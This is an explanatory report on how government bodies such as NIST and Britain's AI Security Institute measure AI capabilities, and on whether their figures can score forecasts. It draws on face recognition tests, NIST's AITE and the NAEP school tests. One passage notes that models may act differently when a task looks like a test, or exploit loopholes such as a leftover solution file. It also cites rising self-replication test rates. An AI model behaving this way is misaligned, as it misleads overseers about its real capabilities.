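# How Governments Measure AI Capabilities, and Whether Their Figures Can Score Forecasts of AI Progress

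## What public bodies measure and what forecasters need from it

An AI capability measurement is a test of what an AI system can do under known conditions, such as whether it can write a working program, find a flaw in a piece of software or answer a hard chemistry question. The companies that build AI systems run such tests and publish many of the results. Governments have long tested narrower products such as face recognition software, and in the past few years several have set up offices to test large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. The governments' figures could also be useful to people who forecast AI progress. These forecasters need ground truth, which is a recorded outcome that everyone agrees in advance to score a forecast against. Economists, for example, score inflation forecasts against the official inflation rate.

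In the United States, AI measurement is the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government's main office for frontier AI, meaning roughly the most capable current models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly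 wealthy countries, compares AI with human abilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has tracked AI through its research service, the Joint Research Centre. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and writes shared guidance on testing.

### The parts of a measurement

A published score depends on both the model and many decisions made by whoever ran the test. The International Network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, covers most of those decisions.

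A tester first needs an exact model version and a way to access it. The access route matters because several companies may host the same model differently. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave several openly available models the same science questions through different hosts, and every model's score varied with the host. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that some hosts cut off long answers and that on one route the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the model.

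A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. If a model's training data contained the tasks or close copies of them (contamination), a high score may reflect memory more than skill. If the best models already get nearly everything right (saturation), their scores no longer show which is better. Tasks can also contain errors. Epoch AI estimates an error rate of 40% or slightly more in the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and rescales the old scores to allow for it.

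Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by rewording instructions or letting it reason for longer. With too little elicitation, a test understates the model's capabilities. If the tester tunes the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, the test can overstate them. The International Network therefore recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the other 20–30%, which the tester does not look at beforehand, for the reported result.

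For tasks with many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, run code and work in a loop. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The tester also sets a token budget, the amount of text (counted in word fragments called tokens) that the model may read and write before the run stops. The tester then scores the output by checking a multiple-choice answer against a key, running code through a test suite or having a second model grade an essay. The scoring rule also covers repeated attempts. A model that gets credit if any of five tries at a task succeeds will usually score higher than the same model given one try.

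Changing one part of a test can change the score substantially. Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks and a limit of 1 million tokens per task. A model solves 48, and 20 of its 52 failures are runs that hit the limit while the model was still working. The tester lets those 20 runs continue to 10 million tokens, and 12 of them end in a correct solution. The score rises to 60%, although the model, tasks, scaffold and scoring rule are the same. A bet that a model would reach 55% by that date would lose under the first limit and win under the second, and the terms of the bet may not specify a limit.

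AISI has measured this effect on real models. It expresses skill at cyber tasks as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a horizon at the frontier of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget. The trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. But on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

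The International Network says testers should always score models the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. A tester who wants to compare models fairly will lean towards one standard setup, while a tester who wants to know the upper limit of what AI can do will tailor the setup to each model. Both approaches are defensible, but they produce different numbers for the same benchmark.

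A score also needs an error margin, and the right margin depends on what the score is used to claim. *New Report* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. For generalized accuracy, a valid standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question scores and n is the number of questions. In the invented test, s is about 0.5 and n is 100, so the standard error is 5 percentage points and a 95% interval around the first score runs from about 38% to 58%. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower, because the only source of chance is variation in the model's performance between attempts at the same questions. One model can therefore clearly outperform another on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that it is better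 at that kind of question.

### From the test to the world

AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These rates measure how often models succeed when a tester sets them the task in a controlled environment, and don't estimate how often models copy themselves elsewhere.

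A model's test results can differ from its effects in the world for several reasons. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators may be testing a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version. A model may also behave differently when the wording of a task suggests a test, or score well without the skill being tested by exploiting a loophole, such as a solution file left in the test environment. Finally, a capability has effects only once somebody wants to use it, can afford it and overcomes any other obstacles.

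Researchers use other methods to measure effects. In a human uplift study, they compare people given an AI system with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. NIST's ARIA programme tests AI applications under varied real-world conditions and combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) reports that AI Watch, the Joint Research Centre's monitoring project, concluded that performance metrics alone do not give policymakers an appropriate way to assess what AI can do. Capability scores can still be useful to a forecaster, but a forecast about jobs or cyberattacks needs data on jobs or cyberattacks, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute.

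A single test also cannot show change over time. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) reserves the word "monitoring" for measurement repeated over time. Its example of a one-off measurement is Gender Shades, a 2018 academic audit which found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response, but showing whether the industry is improving would take a series of audits with comparable tasks and settings. School examiners have worked for decades on keeping tests comparable, using item response theory and linking, which are statistical methods for placing different tests on one scale.

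### The case for public measurement

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, observed that technical progress kept catching governments unprepared. Governments usually responded by convening experts, which was slow and ad hoc, even though the AI field was already producing benchmark results, papers and data that anyone could collect. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no equivalent for AI.

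Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and new capabilities. For systems in use, governments would measure bias, robustness, harm and how far the systems had spread through each sector. For new capabilities, they would track research attention through publication counts, progress through benchmarks, and the inputs to progress (computing power, data, money and talent), which may give earlier warning than performance does. They would also assess how mature AI had become in fields of particular interest, such as software that attacks or defends other software. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the core of this work done inside government, where it would build up skilled staff and stay close to policy decisions. They had in mind tests of commercially available products and did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. CAISI has since gone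 further by evaluating some unreleased models.

They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. The information gap between companies and governments would widen, and unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. Private interests would fund their own measurement schemes, built around commercial concerns.

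Nobody can score the predictions strictly, because they have no dates or thresholds and because governments did build part of what the paper proposed. The prediction about information looks right in direction. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training computation and data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute used the case to show how much depends on what a company chooses to disclose. The prediction about commercial measurement looks less accurate. Venture capitalists do publish a prominent annual survey, but the institute's list of trackers also includes a Stanford University index and non-profit databases.

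The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took up the proposal in 2023 and added mandatory reporting. Private trackers depend on what companies choose to reveal and estimate the rest. A government can require developers to report the same attributes in the same format: the computing power behind a model, its size, the kinds of data it handles and where its training data came from. It could also make cloud companies demand this documentation from customers who train models on their machines. Developers would share the information in confidence where publishing it would be dangerous or commercially damaging. If they did not volunteer it, the law would require them to share it for systems above a risk threshold. The institute acknowledged that British powers mostly apply only within the country, while much frontier AI comes from elsewhere.

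Disclosure would fill many gaps, but a standard reporting form would not by itself make developers' scores fully comparable. Each developer would still choose its own scaffold and budget unless the rules prescribed those too. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles so that governments know when to restrain development. It also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter.

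Private evaluators are faster than public bodies. Epoch AI already runs benchmarks on new models with consistent, documented settings and puts the results in one searchable place. NIST, by contrast, published the initial draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026 and then opened a 60-day comment period. But early scores are the least reliable, because hosts tend to serve new models with more bugs. Epoch AI also relies on public work, since it runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI built.

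Private efforts to measure AI are less likely to last. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some trackers had stopped and that others relied on unpaid volunteers. Amazon's robotics competition, in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, produced comparable results for three years and ended after 2017. Whittlestone and Clark believed it ended because progress had disappointed the company. A series that ends when progress is disappointing is poorly suited to forecasting, because disappointing progress is one of the outcomes a forecaster has to be able to predict.

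Politics is the harder objection. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November officials at the renamed centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark worried about a measurement body with too little connection to policy, but the American case suggests that a close connection has its own dangers.

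Unpublished results may harm the scoring of forecasts more than is obvious. If an office publishes only the results that suit it, the forecasts that can be scored are a skewed sample of those people made, even if the office reports every number honestly.

### What a forecaster needs from an outcome series

Forecasters already predict benchmark scores. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a 2021 analysis of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found that forecasters expected AI events to happen sooner than they did and were especially overconfident on numerical questions, such as the best score on a given test by a given date. Finding these errors required a record of outcomes. Whatever scoring formula is used, the outcome series has to meet four conditions.

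A figure used to score forecasts needs a fixed definition. "The best score of any model on FrontierMath" doesn't specify which models count, what token budget they get, how many attempts they are allowed, or whether a corrected version of the test replaces the faulty one. But a fixed token budget that is generous one year may be too small for the next year's models. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores across budgets, which would let a forecaster choose one point on the curve while the institute keeps extending it.

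Forecasters need to know in advance when a figure will be published. Otherwise they have to predict the office's timetable as well as the technology, and whoever controls the timetable can decide whether a result comes out before or after a deadline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey includes a private index of computing power that came out roughly monthly, but not consistently, which makes it hard to write a forecasting question based on it.

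A published score also needs a stated margin of error. If forecasters are predicting whether a score will exceed 55%, and the published figure is 57% plus or minus 10 points, the parties must have agreed beforehand whether the published figure is enough or the whole interval must be above 55%.

Finally, the figure must still be available when the forecast falls due. A forecaster who tied a year-end question to CAISI's published assessments in early 2026 needed a named substitute by the summer. A series can also become unusable while its office is still publishing. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, and in May 2026 AISI reported that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on the suite's longest tasks almost every time. The suite therefore cannot reliably show when a model reaches a 24-hour horizon on those tasks.

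## NIST's blind tests from face recognition to vision-language models

NIST's face recognition tests have included searches of large photo databases since 2002. Police use such searches to identify people in photographs, and licensing offices use them to catch drivers who apply under a second name. The tests give error rates across several rounds, dozens of developers and a complete change of technology, so they are a useful record of how an official measurement stays comparable or stops being so. In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

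### How a submit-and-run test works

NIST tests algorithms on data that developers cannot see. The main image set for the 2018 round of its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) held 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people. NIST publishes a software interface that specifies how a program will receive a photo and return an answer. Each developer writes an algorithm to fit the interface and sends it to NIST as a compiled library, which runs without revealing how it works. NIST runs every library on its own machines with the same photos and scoring, and publishes the results under the developers' names. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives results for 127 algorithms.

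In each run, the program first takes in a gallery of known people. NIST then gives it new photos, some of people in the gallery and some of people who are not. For each photo, the program returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. NIST counts a miss when the program fails to return the right entry for someone in the gallery, and a false positive when it returns anybody for someone who is not in the gallery. A crash or a failure to find a face in the photo also counts as a miss, so a developer gains nothing by skipping hard photos.

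Developers never hold the photos, so they cannot train on them, but they can still learn something about the hidden data from their results. In 2018 each developer could submit up to seven algorithms, and NIST gave technical feedback after the first phase in February. By the second phase in June, some developers had cut their misses by up to a factor of five. Grother and colleagues read this as a sign of rapid technical progress, and it probably is, but some of the gain may come from developers adjusting to the test. NIST later moved to continuous testing with a limit of one submission every four months, which slows such adjustment.

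Other NIST tests send the test items to developers. NIST has run ActEV, a test of software that spots activities in video, both with and without releasing the test videos. For the 2019 round, NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) invited developers to submit software for NIST to run on sequestered video. In the self-reported version, developers receive the test set, run their systems on their own hardware and send back the outputs. According to NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024), five competitions between 2022 and 2024 used the same test set. This makes their scores easier to compare, but a developer who entered in 2022 had two years to study the videos. Under NIST's *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan*, which covers systems that write software tests, participants also receive the evaluation problems.

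### The fall in error between 2013 and 2018

Grother and colleagues define the miss rate, formally the false negative identification rate, as a function of the number of people in the gallery (N), the number of top candidates considered (R) and the similarity score a candidate must reach (T).

FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for enrolled people where the right entry ranks below R or scores below T ÷ all searches for enrolled people

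The false positive rate has its own formula:

FPIR(N, T) = searches for people not enrolled that return anyone at or above T ÷ all searches for people not enrolled

These formulas serve two kinds of user. A detective with one photo and plenty of time can look through 20 or 50 candidates, so NIST sets T to zero and checks only whether the right person is near the top. A licensing office with tens of thousands of photos a day can't check a list for each one, so NIST raises T until only 1 in 1,000 searches for people who aren't enrolled returns anyone (FPIR = 0.001), then counts the misses.

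NIST's 2014 report covered algorithms that developers had submitted in October 2013. In 2018 NIST rebuilt the image set from that round and ran the new algorithms on it, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The table compares the most accurate algorithm of each round on each measure.

| Miss rate, gallery of 1.6 million | October 2013 | June 2018 | Fewer misses by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
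| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19 |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18 |
| Right person not returned at FPIR = 0.001 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6 |

NIST announced that software had become "20 times better" at searching a database. That roughly matches the first two rows, but the gain was only about 6 times for users who need few false positives. A 2013 forecast of a tenfold improvement by 2018 would have been right on two of these measures and wrong on the third.

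Chance explains very little of the change. The test used about 50,000 searches for enrolled people, so a miss rate of 0.23% means roughly 115 misses. With that many, sampling error would move the rate by only about 0.04 percentage points either way. The improvement was also broad, as at least 28 developers had an algorithm in 2018 that beat the best one from late 2013.

The jump in accuracy came from developers replacing their older algorithms with deep convolutional neural networks, a type of neural network suited to images. Between 2010 and 2013 NEC, the leading developer, had cut its misses by only about 30%. A forecaster who extended that rate of improvement would have expected a top-rank miss rate above 2% in mid-2018, about ten times what NIST measured. NIST's consistent series did not show in advance that the jump was coming, but it recorded the jump's size in the same units as before.

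Even this clean comparison has two limits. Entry was voluntary, and most academic groups and a number of companies that claim to do face recognition did not enter. The figures therefore show the best algorithm submitted, which may not be the best that existed. The photos were also mostly portraits of cooperative subjects, which are much easier to match than photos of faces in a crowd.

### Where the series stopped being comparable

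The 2018 round also introduced a larger image set, with a gallery of up to 12 million people. The new photos looked much like the old ones but turned out to be harder. When NIST ran the 2018 algorithms on both sets with galleries of the same size, miss rates on the new set were roughly double across most of the range. The difference came from how NIST had picked the images. For the old set it had used a face detector as a filter, which threw out many poorly exposed photos, and for the new set it kept more of them. Anyone who compared the old 2013 scores with 2018 scores on the new set would have understated progress. NIST avoided the error because it still had the old images and could run new software on them. (The methods for linking two tests without such a full rerun belong to the next section.)

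The choice of measure matters even more on the new set. In a single year's results, one Microsoft algorithm searching 12 million people missed 0.06% of the time when the right person only had to be in the top 50 and the gallery held all of each person's earlier photos. It missed 0.45% of the time when the right person had to be ranked first and the gallery held only one recent photo of each person. At a false positive rate of 0.001, it missed 15.8% of the time.

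Later changes were smaller but harder to see from outside. According to the release notes in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), in March 2020 NIST removed images that should never have been in the test, such as side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate, although the software had not changed. In December 2020 NIST stopped running searches against the gallery with several photos per person because they took too much computing. A forecast of later results on that gallery could not have been scored. NIST also dropped algorithms from before June 2018 from the current tables, although their results remain in archived editions.

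NIST continued the series for searches against 12 million people with one photo each. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the lowest miss rate in the 2018 summary was 10.7%. By early 2021, the two best algorithms had miss rates between 3% and 5%. The removal of bad images makes these figures less comparable, but probably only slightly, because the 2018 report also gives corrected rates, and the correction at this threshold was only 0.2 percentage points.

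The test is close to saturation when the right person only has to rank first. Grother and colleagues put the best miss rate in 2021 at close to 0.1%. Two years later Idemia, a French biometrics company, had a miss rate of 0.12% in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. (The trade site describes this as matching 99.88% "of 12 million faces", but 12 million is the size of the gallery. The 2018 test ran about 155,000 searches for people in it.) Much of the remaining error comes from ageing, injury and poor photos. NIST kept the series informative by adding harder images. Even the more accurate algorithms in 2021 often missed more than 20% on photos from airport-style kiosks.

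The tests continue under a new name, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot searches, including the 12-million gallery, and that its errors on border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is a vendor's summary of NIST's table. Readers can't infer an error rate from a first-place ranking, and the lowest error rate among all entries may have fallen by more or less than IDEMIA's did.

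NIST also runs a one-to-one track, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. By March 2026 it covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At the default threshold, which allows one false match in a million comparisons, a newcomer, Iris ID, missed 1.08% of matches between border photos and ranked 112th. The track's images have also changed. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the fifteenth edition in under two years, refers readers to older editions for datasets no longer in use.

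A test series can also stop for years, as NIST's large fingerprint search test did before it was relaunched in September 2025 after a 13-year gap. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports Idemia's calculation that its accuracy has improved between five and ten times since 2012. Even if that is right, two results 13 years apart cannot show when the improvement happened, so they could not settle a forecast about any year in between.

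### AITE, the version for vision-language models

NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in late July 2026. It belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI and its evaluations of frontier models. Participants volunteer as data providers or model providers. A data provider contributes an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task for it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST tests on every suitable dataset. NIST (2026) hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and to cover leading academic, industrial and open-source models.

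Any model that fits AITE's interface and evaluation criteria can enter, and NIST tests entries in the order they arrive. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, staff will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST commits to posting results for every submitted system, with the name of the organisation behind it, and to updating its summary reports at least once a year. If NIST does this, a developer that enters cannot hide a bad score, but it can first test privately on similar data and enter only when it expects to do well.

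The evaluation period opened in August 2026. The programme has four phases, starting with a "very limited number" of new tests and models and ending with a large and growing number. The phases have no dates, so a forecaster cannot know when a given company's model will appear.

The first three tests all require a model to interpret images. In the quantum test, the model receives part of a diagram showing how a quantum dot, a tiny structure that traps single electrons, responds to changing voltages. It must give the probabilities that the image shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST (2026) scores the 641 answers by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so a lower score is better. An algorithm built on known physics produced the correct answers, and four experts checked them independently.

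The genomics test has 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data, each with a text list of supposed variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. The model must decide whether the list is entirely correct. NIST (2026) averages the rate at which the model accepts wrong lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

In the public safety test, the model sees three frames from a staged video and answers yes or no to whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 such sets. NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of real footage shows an emergency. After rescaling, the formula is:

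score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A model that always answers "no" scores exactly 1.

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST did not name. Its scores have 95% intervals, which NIST calculates by bootstrapping (rescoring many random resamples of the test items).

The example model did badly on two of the tests. It scored 0.27 on quantum dots, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.30. A program that ignored the image and gave each answer a probability of one third would score 0.22 at worst. On genomics the model scored 0.56, while a program that accepted every list would score 0.50. These tests are far from saturated, although an ill-suited prompt could also explain the poor results.

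The public safety result, 0.0688, is hard to interpret because the results page does not show whether NIST rescaled the score, as its published formula requires. If it did, a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66, so the model must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of emergencies. If NIST reported the score before rescaling, the model did about seven times worse than always answering "no", which would score 0.01. A forecasting question on this test would have to specify the formula as well as the dataset.

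### How far the design carries over to frontier models

The face tests work because a developer can hand over a finished program without giving away its secrets. Frontier developers risk more by handing over a model, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are enough to run it. Companies that sell access online generally keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers, and AITE's data protection rules may not persuade them to send a copy.

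NIST could query the hosted model instead, and might be able to use its existing *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, which covers access credentials as well as software. But one full run of the genomics test would then send all 10,000 images and prompts to the developer's computers. The correct answers would stay at NIST, but a developer with its own experts could work out many of them. Grother and colleagues noted a similar problem in 2021, that customers who use a developer's cloud service may be giving it their images. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the items or train on them, but NIST would have to trust the developer to comply, whereas in the face tests the developer never receives the data.

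Replacing the items after each run would limit the damage but require a new test each time. NIST could also keep the data blind by testing only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The top of the leaderboard would then show the best open model, which may lag behind the best model available.

Hosted models also make results harder to compare over a long series of tests. When the test images change, NIST can rerun a compiled library it has kept to see how much harder the test has become. Nobody can do this with a hosted model after the company has updated or withdrawn it.

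General-purpose models also have no single task. A face search program is built to find faces, so its error rate is close to what a buyer wants to know. A vision-language model might read genome images badly but summarise contracts well. NIST warns that AITE results may not carry over to new data and tasks, and suggests that it might become possible to generalise somewhat once there are many datasets. Even then, anyone who wanted one overall score would have to decide how to weight results on quantum dots against results on emergencies, and a different weighting could change which model ranks first.

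AITE leans towards a standard elicitation setup over one tailored to each model. The quantum and public safety tests use one fixed prompt, and none of the three specifications mentions tools or repeated attempts. The specifications give no rule for a model that refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format. The face tests would count either as a miss, and AITE needs an equally firm rule because chat models sometimes refuse.

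AITE is most promising for narrow forecasting questions, such as the lowest error that any submitted model will reach on "QDC Patches v1.0", the first quantum dot dataset. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, so each question has to include the version number. The leaderboard has only one model, which is unnamed, so there is no trend to forecast from yet.

### Tailored assessments and their cost

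NIST is also developing an approach in which organisations build their own assessments instead of taking a common test. The TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which NIST released in draft as NIST AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for doing this. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes an assessment as a set of events and tools that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October 2026.

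The case for tailoring tests is strong when the aim is to choose or check a system. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters learns little from a score on a quantum dot test. It needs to test the whole system, including the hospital's own documents, instructions and staff checks, for errors that would harm its patients.

The results are hard to compare because each organisation makes those choices separately. Suppose a hospital finds that a model handles 92% of its letters acceptably, and an insurer finds that the same model handles 81% of its claims acceptably. The gap could come from the documents, the prompts or the strictness of the reviewers, and nobody can tell which. If the hospital reports 95% a year later with a new model and a revised checklist, its own two figures can't be compared either. Averaging hundreds of such results would not fix this, because the mix of organisations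 and tests would change from year to year.

Tests can be tailored to some extent without that loss. In its face tests, NIST runs each algorithm on the same images and then reports separate error rates for detectives and for licensing offices. AITE lets an outside organisation bring its own task, but gives that task to every suitable model under the same rules. Organisations that use TEVV-Athlon could add one shared event, with the same items, settings and scoring, to their own events and compare results on it. But every organisation that ran the shared event would hold a copy of its items, which would make it much harder to keep them out of training data.

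## How school tests stay comparable across decades

NIST kept its old face photos, so it could run the same software on the old and new sets and measure how much harder the new photos were. School examiners cannot retest the teenagers who took a reading test in 1984, and some of the questions those students answered are now public or out of date. Examiners have had to link old results to new ones by other means, and in one well-documented case the link failed.

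### A test built to measure change

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its long-term trend series, which is still running, covers ages 9, 13 and 17 and goes back to 1971 in reading. Mahnken (2026), in *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens*, reports that the average score for 9-year-olds has risen 4 points since 2022, on a scale from 0 to 500.

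NAEP draws nationally representative samples, which matters because an average score can change when different people take the test. *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (Stedman, 2009) contrasts NAEP with the SAT, a college admissions test. Much of the fall in the average SAT score came from a change in who was taking the test, though observers often read the fall as a collapse in American schooling.

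According to Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, NAEP's founders planned to publish individual questions with the percentage of pupils who answered each one correctly, much like an opinion poll, and did not want a score. After the first reading and mathematics tests, they released roughly half the questions so that the public could see what the tests involved. They never reused a published question, so each round needed new ones. The average percentage correct then depended on the questions as well as the pupils, and nobody could separate the two. An average across AI benchmarks has the same weakness whenever someone replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one.

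In 1983 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit testing organisation, took over NAEP. It introduced item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Pupils who answer different questions can then receive scores on the same scale, as long as each reused question is as difficult as it was before.

### The reading scores of 1986

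In 1986 that condition was not met. Only two years after the previous test, average reading scores had fallen sharply among 17-year-olds and less among 9-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly.

According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), NAEP's officials did not believe the result because the 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in the other subjects tested that year. Commercial test publishers and state testing offices had also seen no similar decline. Officials looked for faults in the sampling, the statistics and the choice of questions. They even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset some pupils. None of this explained the fall, and they held back the planned report on reading trends.

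The US Education Department appointed an outside panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel found the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked pupils more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which suggested that the changes had mainly hurt weaker pupils. The panel thought the 1984 average might have been too high as well. Tougher graduation rules could have pushed some weak students out of school, leaving a stronger group of 17-year-olds to take the test.

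One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and came from changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics (teaching children to sound out words). Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to produce such a drop in two years.

ETS settled part of the argument with an experiment in 1988, when it gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. Any gap between the two sets of results, beyond chance, had to come from the tests. The analysis appears in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), usually cited as Beaton and Zwick. According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the report concluded that the apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. It also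 found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The report also describes the results as "not fully understood".

"Context" here means where a question sits in the booklet and which questions come before it. A pupil may do worse on a passage near the end of a session than on the same passage at the start. ETS had reused the questions' old difficulty ratings, so when pupils found the questions harder in their new places, its estimates of their reading ability came out too low.

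The report stated a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after the question had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

NAEP never restored the missing 1986 reading result. The official table in the Digest of Education Statistics, *Percent of students at or above selected reading proficiency levels* (1999), skips from 1984 to 1988, so a forecast of the 1986 result could not have been scored.

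Officials caught the error because the fall in scores was too large to believe, which is also worrying for forecasters. If the same changes had produced a believable gain of a few points, NAEP would probably have published it. This safeguard is weaker still for AI, where scores sometimes jump because of real progress, as they did in NIST's face recognition tests, so an artificial jump could easily be mistaken for a real one.

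### Updating a test without breaking the series

The drawback of the rule from 1990 is that a test that never changes will gradually stop covering what schools teach. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) calls the conflict between current content and stable measurement a fundamental tension. For example, NAEP's first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds, published in 1970, included calculation with a slide rule.

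NAEP dealt with this by running two tests. The main assessment follows changes in the curriculum, and the long-term trend assessment stays as close as possible to its old form. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, traces their full separation to the 1986 anomaly. For years afterwards, the trend test reused the same booklets and procedures. Zwick (1992) notes that NAEP became much more cautious even about changes that seemed trivial.

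The two tests do not always give the same result. Both assessed science in 1996, and the gap between boys and girls was larger on the trend test, even after Kolen adjusted for the different scales. He suspects this is partly because the trend test relied more on multiple-choice questions. Both results are official and neither is obviously wrong, so a forecaster asking about "the gender gap in American science scores" would have to specify which test.

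Some changes are unavoidable. By 2004 American law required NAEP to accommodate pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* notes that the trend series had never offered accommodations before. The trend test also stopped using tape recordings to pace pupils through the questions and dropped "I don't know" as an answer option. NAEP therefore ran a bridge study, in which one sample took the test under the old procedures and another took it under the new ones. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP continued the series on the same scale.

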